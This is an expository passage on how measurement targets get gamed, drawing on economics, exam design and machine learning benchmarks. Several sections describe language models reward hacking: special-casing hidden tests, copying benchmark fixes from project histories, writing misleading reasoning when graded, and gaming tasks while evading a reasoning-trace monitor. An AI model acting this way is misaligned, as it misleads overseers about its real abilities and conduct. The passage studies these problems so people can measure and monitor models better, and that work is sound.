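For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the record of ordinary use, such as how often users rewrite its summaries or undo its changes to their code. These records matter most if a model can tell a test from ordinary work, because its test results may then be a poor guide to its other behavior. The records can also reveal effects that no fixed set of questions covers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system that gradually changed its user's preferences, and they argued that tests on fixed datasets cannot detect this kind of feedback. But if a developer trains the model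 on these records, they become part of the reward, and the model will learn to influence them.

### Speed checks and exam questions

In practice, most secrecy is partial. Pupils know they will have a history exam, for example, but not which questions it will contain. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the argument for partial secrecy to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they could not know which part the examiners would choose.

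Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, found that this is true only for some learners. He compared examiners with police who want drivers to slow down. Suppose a road is 100 miles long, ten patrols can each watch one mile, and a driver gains 1 unit from speeding over each mile. If the police publish the patrols' positions, the driver slows down for those ten miles and speeds over the other 90. If they keep the positions secret, each mile has a one-in-ten chance of being watched, and the driver slows down everywhere if the fine is more than 10 units and otherwise speeds the whole way.

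| What the police announce | Chance of a patrol on each mile | Miles at legal speed with a fine of 5 | Miles at legal speed with a fine of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% everywhere | 0 | 100 |
| The exact positions | 100% on ten miles, 0% elsewhere | 10 | 10 |
| Only that every patrol is within one 40-mile stretch | 25% in the stretch, 0% elsewhere | 40 | 40 |

Secrecy is ten times as effective as publication when the fine is 20, but useless when the fine is 5, because it then spreads the penalty so thinly that drivers still gain by speeding.

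An exam that can cover only ten of 100 topics works in the same way. Pupils who learn easily will study all 100 for a one-in-ten chance of using each. Pupils who find every topic hard may give up, although they would have learned the ten if the teacher had named them. Lazear therefore recommended announcing the exact requirements to people who find learning hard. The result depends on how large the reward is relative to the effort of learning, and on the examiner being able to test only a limited amount.

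The last row of the table is a compromise between secrecy and publication, and with the weak fine it works better than either. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, showed that police who want to minimize crime may do best with random periods of intense surveillance. Concentrating patrols raises the risk for some drivers enough to deter them, whereas the same patrols spread evenly might deter nobody. A teacher could likewise name 40 topics and test ten of them.

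Drivers slow down when the average fine is larger than the gain from speeding, even if they don't dislike risk. This will matter for language models.

### Secret weights

Ederer and colleagues studied a different kind of secret, in which the people being judged know every measure but not how much each will count. Suppose a government wants hospital managers to cut both waiting times and infections. Half the managers find waiting times slightly easier to cut, half find infections easier, and only the managers know which they find easier.

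If the government publishes equal weights, every manager puts all his effort into his easier task. Paying more for the harder task would correct this, but the government does not know which task each manager finds harder. Offering two contracts and letting managers choose does not work either, because a manager who finds waiting times easier will pick the contract that pays more for waiting times. Ederer and colleagues prove that no choice of published contracts can get both kinds of manager to work on both tasks if pay rises linearly with each measure.

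Their remedy is to commit to choosing between two pay formulas by coin toss. One formula pays more for reducing waiting times and the other for reducing infections. A risk-averse manager does some of both, because he fears having worked only on the task that turns out to pay little.

In the simplest version, the coin decides which task is paid at all. Let β be the pay for each unit of measured performance, λ how many times as costly effort is on the harder task, and r the manager's aversion to risk. Solving the model for this case gives the difference between his effort on the easier task and his effort on the harder one:

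log λ / (rβ)

The formula holds when r is large enough for him to work on both tasks. More risk aversion or higher pay narrows the difference, and a stronger preference for one task widens it. The table shows the efforts when β = 1 and the harder task costs 10 percent more.

| Risk aversion r | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0 |
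| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

A manager who is indifferent to risk ignores the harder task completely. He behaves exactly as he would if the government published a formula that paid half a unit for each task.

The insurance has a price. For any coin-toss contract, some published contract produces the same total effort with less risk, and managers want higher pay for bearing the extra risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published contract is better in any of these cases:

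- the managers have no private knowledge of which task suits them
- they are not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks
- the government does not much mind unbalanced effort

The coin toss outperforms every published linear contract when the managers only slightly prefer one task to another, or when they are very risk-averse and the measurements have little noise. It also does better when the noise is small or nearly the same in both measures.

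A published contract could match the coin toss at lower cost if it were complicated enough, but Ederer and colleagues doubt that people would understand it. They also point to an earlier model by MacDonald and Marx (2001) in which each task either succeeds or fails, as is true of many real targets. In that model, random weights would not lead even a risk-averse person to hedge, because effort changes the chance of success and not the size of the result.

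The result is a theorem, and the evidence behind it concerns gaming of published formulas. *U.S. News* ranked American law schools with published weights, including 40 percent for reputation and 25 percent for selectivity. Schools cut full-time enrollment to raise the median test score of admitted students, and created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. In 2010 the magazine announced that it would be less open about its method. Testing the theory would require comparing schools ranked by a secret formula with schools ranked by a published one.

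### Objections to secrecy

A coin toss can result in unequal pay for equal work. In the table, two managers with r = 0.5 may work equally hard on the same tasks, yet one earns 0.33 units and the other 0.14. Managers could fairly object even if the average effect on patients is good. The government also has to keep its promise to choose at random. An official who chose the weights after seeing the results could reward friends, and managers would have no way to prove it.

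This argument is older in computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding how a system works makes it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy. Designers who trust it may leave flaws in place, and outsiders cannot look for them. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher should stay secure even after the enemy has stolen it. In modern practice, designers publish the method and protect only the key, which is short and easy to change.

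For an exam, this means publishing the subject, format and marking rules, and hiding only the questions. This partly answers the fairness objection, since everyone can criticize the rules in advance. It does not help a pupil whose question contained a mistake, unless the examiners also publish the questions afterward. Secret weights are harder to defend, because the weights determine what the organization is for, and staff and the public have a legitimate interest in arguing about them.

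### A random grader is an average grader

A developer can copy the coin toss by drawing one grader at random for each output. Suppose the policy produces output y with probability π(y), grader j gives it the score Rⱼ(y), and training draws grader j with probability pⱼ. The expected reward is

Σ_y π(y) × [Σⱼ pⱼ Rⱼ(y)]

= Σ_y π(y) × R̄(y), where R̄(y) is the average of the graders' scores.

The second line is the expected reward from one grader that always gives the average score. Training that maximizes expected reward therefore has the same objective in both cases, and the random draws only add noise, which slows learning. The policy is like the manager with r = 0, who does not hedge.

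A randomly drawn grader therefore has the same weakness as the mean rule in the previous section. On average, it gives a higher score to the answer that received 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8 than to the sound answer that received 2 from every reward model.

The equality assumes that the draw does not depend on the output and that nothing in the prompt reveals which grader was drawn. If medical questions always went to the same grader, the policy would learn that grader's preferences on medical questions. Algorithms that clip or rank rewards also break the exact equality, though not in a way designed to produce hedging.

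Lazear's result does carry over, because his drivers respond to the average fine. If a developer has 100 checks for an answer and can run only one, drawing it at random gives the same incentive on average as running them all. Always running the same check would leave the qualities that the other 99 measure unrewarded. Random choice is useful as a way of averaging the checks without running them all, and it has the same weaknesses as averaging.

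A developer who wants hedging has to build risk aversion into the reward. One way is to transform each score x into −e⁻ˣ, so that a very low score lowers the average more than a very high score raises it. The sound answer then averages −0.14, higher than the uneven answer's −0.29. The randomness again makes no difference, since averaging all five transformed scores gives the same result. The cautious combining rules in the previous section also tried to build in risk aversion, and in later tests they did not outperform the mean.

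### Hidden tests that still set the reward

Keeping the graders secret does not help if their scores still train the policy. A hospital manager has to find out what the inspectors look for before he can arrange it, but training makes a policy more likely to repeat whatever scored well, even if it has no information about the graders.

Suppose a developer trains a policy to write programs and rewards each one that passes a set of hidden tests. The tests check only a few inputs, and one program in 1,000 happens to pass by handling those inputs as special cases without solving the problem. If each round of training multiplies the odds of this trick by 1.1, half the programs use it after 73 rounds, even though the policy has never seen a test. A secret grader chosen at the start of training and kept throughout would fail in the same way.

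Secrecy can protect a test only if its results are not used to reward the policy. People can still learn from the results, as they do with a private benchmark, but the test gradually becomes less reliable if a developer repeatedly uses it to choose between models.

### How benchmark questions leak

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models. Its questions or answers can reach a model or its developer in several ways. Developers train models on text from the web, which contains public benchmarks, their solutions and discussions of them. Many coding tasks come from real software projects, whose fixes were public before the benchmark existed. A model with access to the internet or to a project's files can look up the answer during the test. If a model runs on its developer's computers, testers must send the questions there.

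Leaks inflate scores and can reverse rankings. If a model can solve a share p of the tasks on its own and answers every task in a leaked share l correctly, its score is p + l(1 − p). A model that can solve 50 percent of the tasks and has seen 30 percent of them scores 65 percent. It outranks a better model that can solve 60 percent and has seen none. If both had seen the same 30 percent, the better model would still lead, but by 7 points instead of 10.

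Coding benchmarks have recently had these problems. SWE-bench gives a model a problem report from an open-source project, asks it to repair the code, and checks the repair with the project's own tests. OpenAI published a checked subset, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024 because some of the original tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the subset "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

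OpenAI had found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 percent of the benchmark. In at least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 problems, the tests rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark, which had already been through one round of checking.

SWE-bench Pro tried to limit leaks by dividing its tasks. According to Verdent, a seller of coding tools, 731 of its 1,865 tasks are public, 858 are held out with no published results, and 276 are private with a separate ranking. Yet by July 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes tasks that were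 too strict, too vague or misleading because they came from real projects and were not written as test questions.

Broken tasks and leaks make each other worse. Suppose a test requires a piece of code to have a particular name that the problem report never mentions. A model that has memorized the original repair will pass, while a good programmer who has not seen it will fail. Such tasks reward memorization, which the benchmark's designers wanted to exclude.

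Models also found answers during the test. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, describes a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models. Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project history or the web in 63 percent of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

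These figures are secondhand, and Cursor competes with some of the companies whose models it tested. If accurate, they suggest that lookups mattered less than the 63 percent implies. Retrieved solutions accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking retrieval lowered it by only 14, so the model could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the repair. The 73 percent may still be too high, because blocking access doesn't remove solutions the model memorized in training.

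### What replacing a benchmark costs

Private questions leak more slowly, but fewer people can check them. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps most problems in its FrontierMath benchmark unpublished. In June 2026 it issued a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42 percent of the benchmark's problems. Outside mathematicians would probably have found some of these errors sooner if they could have read the problems.

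Publishing a test does not guarantee that people will find its faults. The faults in SWE-bench Verified remained for 18 months while the benchmark was public. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier for the same point about software, that open code is safer only if people study it.

Corrections also mean that old and new scores are not directly comparable. When Epoch AI launched the hardest part of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of the 43 problems in the corrected set.

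Suppose the hardest problems had the average share of errors, and every error caused a right answer to be marked wrong. A perfect model would then have scored 58 percent on the old set, and a score of 5 there would correspond to about 9 on the new one. These errors therefore explain very little of the rise to 97.6. They matter much more in the middle of the scale, where an old score of 40 would correspond to about 69, so an unchanged model could seem to improve by 29 points.

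The ARC Prize Foundation, which sets puzzles that people find easy and models find hard, tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, since their developers' computers have to receive the puzzles. It keeps a fully private set for contest entries that run without internet access. It has also replaced the whole benchmark as models caught up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent on the first version. The foundation's own paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave a preview release of the same model 0.37 percent on the third version. The third version tests different skills, and scores on the two versions cannot be converted into each other.

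Even with the same secret puzzles, a score depends on how the test is run. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard test software and 99.9 percent with software that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. Anyone comparing an old score with a new one needs to know that the test was run the same way.

Benchmark designers can link an old version to a new one by running the same models on both. This works only while the older models remain available, and the extra runs cost money. School examiners instead carry some questions over from one year's exam to the next and use them to put both years on one scale. Those questions stay in use the longest, so they are the most likely to leak. If pupils or models have seen them, everyone does unusually well on the old questions, so the new exam looks harder than it is and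 the adjustment raises every score.

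## Measures that inform but carry no reward: Deming's advice and the held-out set

Nobody needs to hide a measure from people who gain nothing by raising it. Campbell trusted the census more than Chicago's vote counts for roughly this reason. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, wanted managers to keep measuring but stop paying, ranking or threatening people based on the results. Machine learning researchers follow a similar rule when they set aside data that a model never trains on.

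### Deming's case against quotas and ratings

In his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, Deming attacked quotas, management by numerical goal, and annual merit ratings. A quota measures output but not quality. One of his examples was an airline clerk who had to answer 25 calls an hour and be courteous to every caller. When her computer was slow, she could not do both, and nobody had told her which mattered more.

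Deming objected to numerical goals because they come without a method. A stable process will keep varying within the same predictable limits whatever goal a manager announces. An unstable process is unpredictable, so any goal for it is a guess. In both cases improvement requires changing the process, and workers who lack the power to do that can still change the reported number.

Deming argued that merit ratings favor people who do well within the existing system over people who try to improve it. He also argued that they credit or blame individuals for differences that the system produced, which he illustrated with a box of beads.

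### The red bead experiment

Moore (2010), who attended one of Deming's seminars in 1991, recalls him recruiting "willing workers" from the audience for a company that produced white beads. Martin describes a version with six workers, in which a box holds 4,000 beads, 800 of them red. Each day every worker mixes the beads and draws out 50 with a 50-hole paddle. The standard is 50 white beads a day, because the customer refuses red ones.

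A fifth of the beads are red, so a worker who draws 50 beads gets 10 red ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.8. The chance of drawing no red beads is less than 1 in 70,000. One of six workers would meet the standard of no red beads about once in 50 years.

This invented run shows what a manager might see over four days.

| Worker | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total red beads |
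|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 37 |
| Ben | 11 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 33 |
| Carl | 10 | 13 | 8 | 12 | 43 |
| Dora | 14 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 44 |
| Eve | 9 | 10 | 13 | 7 | 39 |
| Finn | 12 | 8 | 17 | 11 | 48 |

Ann has the best first day, receives a bonus, and then draws twice as many red beads. Dora has the worst, receives a warning, and then draws five fewer. An extreme draw is usually followed by one closer to 10, whatever the manager does, but the manager may conclude that praise makes workers careless and that threats work. Ben finishes 15 beads ahead of Finn, but the best and worst totals among six identical workers differ by about 14 on average, so the others can't learn anything by copying him.

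Deming's alternative was a control chart. In *The Red Bead Experiment*, Reshef has students plot the counts around their overall average, here 10.2. The usual limits are three standard deviations from the average, at about 1.6 and 18.7. All 24 counts fall between them, so the chart gives no reason to look for a cause in any one worker. A count of 22 would be worth asking about because it is above the upper limit.

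The same counts are useful for studying the system. Their average has a standard error of about 0.6 beads, so if the company switched to a supplier whose beads were only 10 percent red, the drop in the average from about 10 red beads to 5 would be easy to detect.

The arithmetic treats each dip as a random sample, which is not quite right, since a paddle picks up beads mechanically. *Deming's red bead experiment and mechanical sampling* (Edwards, 1998) derives a separate variance formula for this case and shows that the share of red beads is still an unbiased estimate of the process's defect rate.

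A larger limitation is that Deming designed a job in which skill has no effect. His experiment shows that a ranking can be due entirely to chance, but not how often real rankings are. Suppose workers' true averages differed with a standard deviation of 1 bead. After four days, only a third of the variance in their average counts would reflect skill. After 32 days, four-fifths would, and a ranking would be fairly reliable. Measuring for longer reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't prevent gaming, because a worker whose pay depends on red beads still has a reason to hide some.

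### Two jobs for one test

In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (2013), the economist Derek Neal reaches a similar conclusion about schools. He argues that a single test cannot both track how much pupils learn and determine how well teachers do their jobs.

As the Shanker Institute's *So Many Purposes, So Few Tests* explains, examiners often reuse some questions to compare one year's pupils with the next. This and a steady format make the test predictable. Teachers whose pay depends on the test can coach pupils on the familiar formats and questions, which raises scores more than learning. The scores then overstate progress and reward coaching over good teaching. Researchers have repeatedly found that results on two tests of the same subject diverge when only one has high stakes.

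Neal recommends separate systems for setting teachers' pay and tracking learning. The test that decides pay should have new questions and formats each time. It doesn't need a stable scale, because work by Neal and Gadi Barlevy shows that rankings are enough to motivate teachers (Neal 2023). In their scheme, Pay for Percentile, each pupil competes with pupils elsewhere who started at a similar level, and a teacher earns more when her pupils rank higher. The test that tracks learning can repeat questions, since no teacher gains by coaching for it.

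Deming would have disliked the first half of this design. If pupils' ranks depended only on chance, the average rank of a class of 25 would still vary with a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentile points, and the scheme would pay teachers for that variation. Neal's argument for the second half is stronger, because it requires only that one measure carry no reward.

### The objection that nobody will care

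A measure with no consequences may have no effect, like the English ambulance target before managers' jobs depended on it. The data may also be collected carelessly. The census that Campbell trusted undercounted young black men, and pupils may not try hard on a test that does not count. The trend is still accurate if they try equally little every year, but if their effort declines, the test will show a fall in learning that has not happened.

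Part of the answer is to hold people responsible for the accuracy of a measurement and not for its result. In the red bead experiment, two inspectors independently count each worker's red beads, and a chief inspector checks their counts. The inspectors gain nothing from a low count, but they are still responsible for counting accurately.

A language model answers test questions whether or not they affect its reward, but its developer may neglect an unrewarded test and let it go out of date. A measure is also useful only if the developer acts on it, and acting on it can corrupt it too.

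### Choosing the best of 1,000

Machine learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They adjust the model's parameters on the training data. They use the validation data to compare versions of the model, for example to decide when to stop training or how strong a KL penalty to use. They keep the test data for a final measurement. Researchers often call both the validation and test sets "held-out" because they train the model on neither. But they use validation scores to choose among versions, so those scores are not held-out measures in the stricter sense.

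Choosing the version with the highest score favors versions that got lucky. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions, and each would answer 80 percent of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. The best of 1,000 independent scores is about 3.2 standard errors above the average, so the winner scores about 84 percent. On new questions it would score about 80 percent, just as Ann's count returned to normal.

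| Equally good versions compared | Winner's advantage in standard errors | Overstatement with 1,000 questions | Overstatement with 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

Real versions of a model tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces the overstatement. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the winner's advantage halves to about 2 points. Versions also differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer is still sensible. If their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner scores about 5 points above the average version, of which about 2 are real and about 3 are overstatement.

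The simple remedy is to pick the best model on validation data and then measure it once on test data. Problems arise when the developer dislikes the test result, changes the model and tests it again.

### How repeated testing goes wrong

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how quickly feedback can add up when each new attempt uses the results of earlier ones. They study machine learning competitions like those on Kaggle, where competitors submit predicted labels for a test set whose true labels are secret, and a public leaderboard shows their scores.

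In their attack, a competitor submits many sets of random guesses to a yes-or-no contest and keeps the sets that score above 50 percent. She then submits their majority vote. Each set she kept matches the secret labels slightly more often than chance, and voting combines these small advantages. With 4,000 labels behind the leaderboard, the best of 1,000 random sets would score about 52.6 percent. By a rough calculation, the majority vote would score about 61 percent, although it would do no better than chance on other data.

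An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a randomly chosen label, so no model could do better than 50 percent on new data. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept only those that correlated in the same direction in the held-out data, and combined the 500 strongest into a model. The model had an apparent accuracy of over 63 percent on both sets, because the analyst had used the held-out data to select attributes that matched its labels by chance.

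### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can study the training data freely but can ask about the held-out data only through the algorithm:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm calculates its accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus a little random noise, the algorithm returns the training accuracy.
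3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out accuracy with some noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose a model scores 82 percent on the training data and 81 percent on the held-out data. The algorithm returns 82, and the analyst learns only that the training score is about right. If another model scores 90 and 81, the algorithm returns a number close to 81 and the budget shrinks.

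The method comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that hardly change if any one person's record changes. If the answers hardly depend on any single held-out example, the analyst cannot fit her model to the peculiarities of those examples. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery. In another experiment, where 20 attributes carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good model.

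The theoretical guarantee is much harder to use. The formula in the proof requires about 7 million held-out examples to keep 1,000 answers within 5 points of the truth with 95 percent confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say that these values are not meant for direct application, and they used looser settings in their experiments. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set, although the number of good ones can be far larger.

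### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy for leaderboards, the Ladder, is simpler. It stores a competitor's best published score and compares the score of each new submission with it. If the new score is better by more than a fixed margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

With a margin of 1 point, a competitor at 80 percent who submits a model that scores 80.6 still sees 80. If her next model scores 81.4, she sees 81. If the one after scores 75, she still sees 81 and does not learn how much worse it was. The majority-vote attack depends on learning which guesses did slightly better than chance, and the Ladder withholds most of that information.

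Blum and Hardt proved that an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows at most with the cube root of that number's logarithm. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 can therefore multiply the ordinary leaderboard's error by 10, but it raises the limit on the Ladder's error by only about 44 percent. They also designed a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, using the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, this version overstated the result only slightly, while the ordinary leaderboard's error was large.

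They also used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings for 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the top ten changed only slightly. This test is less informative because little overfitting had occurred in that contest. It shows that the Ladder does no harm, but not that it prevents much overfitting. They suggest that people who check only whether a new model clearly beats their old one are already doing what the Ladder does.

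The protection weakens if one competitor has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Halving the error takes about eight times as many examples.

Both methods restrict how much people learn from a test, so they suit a developer who compares a limited number of finished models. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output, so it cannot use them. Restricting feedback also cannot correct a fault in the test itself, such as a bias toward long answers.

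### Reasoning traces

Many current language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers read these traces, often with the help of another model, because a model that games a task may describe what it is doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that this source of evidence may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

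In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines on reinforcement learning, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include a rule that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The rule exists because, as OpenAI explained in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, a model whose reward depends on its reasoning may learn to write misleading reasoning.

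OpenAI has not always followed this rule. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that graders read traces during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the traces less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

Hiding traces from graders removes only the direct pressure on the traces. The policy writes the trace and the answer as one text, so a reward for the answer also reinforces the reasoning before it. Researchers do not yet know whether this makes traces less reliable, and the indirect evidence conflicts. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study, published with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, of how often models can follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word.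 Reinforcement learning reduced this ability more than tenfold, which is reassuring because a model that cannot control its trace will struggle to disguise it. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that reinforcement learning can increase such control. It expects more capable models to be harder to monitor, though it describes its measures as imperfect. Following an instruction about word choice, as models did in the first study, also differs from hiding a trick that nobody asked for.

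Some researchers would deliberately include traces in the reward. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a model when its trace is informative about its output, without using a monitor's verdict. This made traces easier to monitor in three models whose traces had become less readable, including one that had trained against a monitor. But the reward also makes informativeness a target, so it is unclear whether the gain would survive much longer training.

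Developers can also create indirect pressure through their own choices. Suppose they train ten versions of a model. Five are honest, four game their tasks and reveal it in their traces, and one games its tasks without revealing it. Discarding every version that a monitor flags lowers the share that game their tasks from five in ten to one in six, but the monitor cannot identify the remaining version that does. To find it, the developers need evidence they did not use to choose among the versions, such as a close reading of each version's work.

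## Weak incentives: multitask pay and the KL penalty

Deming wanted managers to stop rewarding measured results altogether. A milder remedy is to keep the reward but make it small. Economists define the power of an incentive as how much pay changes when the measured result changes by one unit. A salesperson who lives on commission has a high-powered incentive, and a clerk on a fixed salary has none. Lower power gives people less reason to game a number, but also less reason to work. Developers of language models face a similar choice when they set the strength of a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes the model for moving away from a reference policy.

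### Competing tasks

Around 1990, standard economic models could not explain why so many employees earned a fixed wage, even in jobs where their employers could measure results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, offered an explanation. Most jobs combine several tasks, some much easier to measure than others, so pay for one task affects which tasks people work on as well as how hard they work.

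Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well.

Which view is right depends on two assumptions. The first is that tasks compete, so effort on one makes further effort on the other harder. The second is that people do some work without performance pay. A teacher on a fixed salary still teaches, and may enjoy it up to a point. Economists who modeled a single task could ignore this effort because it did not change the best contract. With two tasks it matters, because strong performance pay for one can drive out the effort people would otherwise put into the other.

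### A worked pay example

Suppose a teacher puts effort *a* into basic skills, which a test measures, and effort *b* into creative thinking, which nobody can measure. Her effort costs her

½(a² + b²) + ½ab

The last term makes the tasks compete. One more unit of *a* costs her about a + ½b, and one more unit of *b* costs about b + ½a. She cares about both tasks enough to work on each, unpaid, until the next unit costs her 1. The school then pays her a bonus of *p* for each unit of *a*, so she works on basic skills until the next unit costs 1 + p:

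a + ½b = 1 + p

b + ½a = 1

The solution is a = (0.5 + p)/0.75 and b = (0.5 − 0.5p)/0.75.

Suppose a unit of either kind of effort is worth 2 to the teacher and the school together, 1 as her satisfaction and 1 as the school's benefit. Their joint gain is the value of all the effort minus its cost. The bonus doesn't affect this gain, since it only moves money from the school to the teacher. The last column repeats the calculation for a school in which creative thinking is worth 3.

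| Bonus p | Basic skills a | Creative thinking b | Joint gain, both worth 2 | Joint gain, creative thinking worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.13 | 2.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A bonus of 1 equals the school's benefit from a unit of basic skills. It would be the best bonus if the teacher had no other task, but here it makes the teacher stop teaching creative thinking. The best bonus is 0.5 when both tasks are worth 2, and zero when creative thinking is worth 3. Each extra unit of *a* displaces half a unit of *b*, so the best bonus is the school's benefit from *a* minus half its benefit from *b*.

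If creative thinking were worth 4, the rule would set the bonus at −0.5, which is a fine for good test scores. A teacher could easily avoid the fine by letting scores drop, so the school's best choice is no bonus.

Weak pay recovers at most a quarter of what the school loses by being unable to measure creative thinking. If the school could measure both tasks, it would pay 1 for each, and the joint gain would be 2.67. The best bonus on basic skills alone raises the gain from 2.00 to 2.17.

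In the example, the best bonus is lower if the test is noisy and the teacher dislikes uncertain pay. It falls to 0.29, for example, when her risk aversion multiplied by the variance of the noise equals 1. If work on one task instead makes the other easier, so that the cost formula subtracts ½ab, the best bonus rises to 1.5 because it increases both kinds of effort.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a more extreme case, in which people care only about how much attention they give in total, not how they divide it among tasks. A homeowner wants a builder to be punctual, careful and courteous, but can measure only the finishing date. Any bonus for punctuality draws all the builder's attention to speed. If a job done without care is worthless, the best contract has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this explained why home remodeling contracts rarely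 reward timely completion while commercial construction contracts often do, since commercial buyers can specify and check quality.

### Evidence from factories, schools and clinics

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, ran an experiment with 126 workers in five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian. The workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks and alarm devices. Managers counted each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5 percent of the products and did not record who had made them. On one day, workers could earn a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. On another, they received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. Half the workers got the bonus first. Inspectors hired by the researchers secretly checked everything the workers made.

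Output was 16 percent higher with the bonus than with the letter, and the estimated defect rate was 72 percent higher. Nearly all of both increases came from workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage, whose output rose by 29 percent and defect rate by 97 percent. Workers already on piece rates produced only about 4 percent more, with no significant change in defects. The published version, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), likewise finds a significant loss of quality only among flat-wage workers.

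The defect figures probably overstate the damage, because workers made no mistakes in about a quarter of the hours observed and the statistical method, which compares logarithms, exaggerates the step from no defects to one. On a plain average, workers made 1.2 percent of the mistakes they could have made with the letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Output still rose after the researchers subtracted the defects. But the bonus added about 40 percent to base pay, and Hong and colleagues did not calculate whether it was worth the money.

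The same experiment shows the drawback of weak pay where effort is low. The letter alone raised flat-wage workers' output by about 21 percent over an ordinary day, and the bonus raised it by about 50 percent, so the flat wage had left much of their capacity unused.

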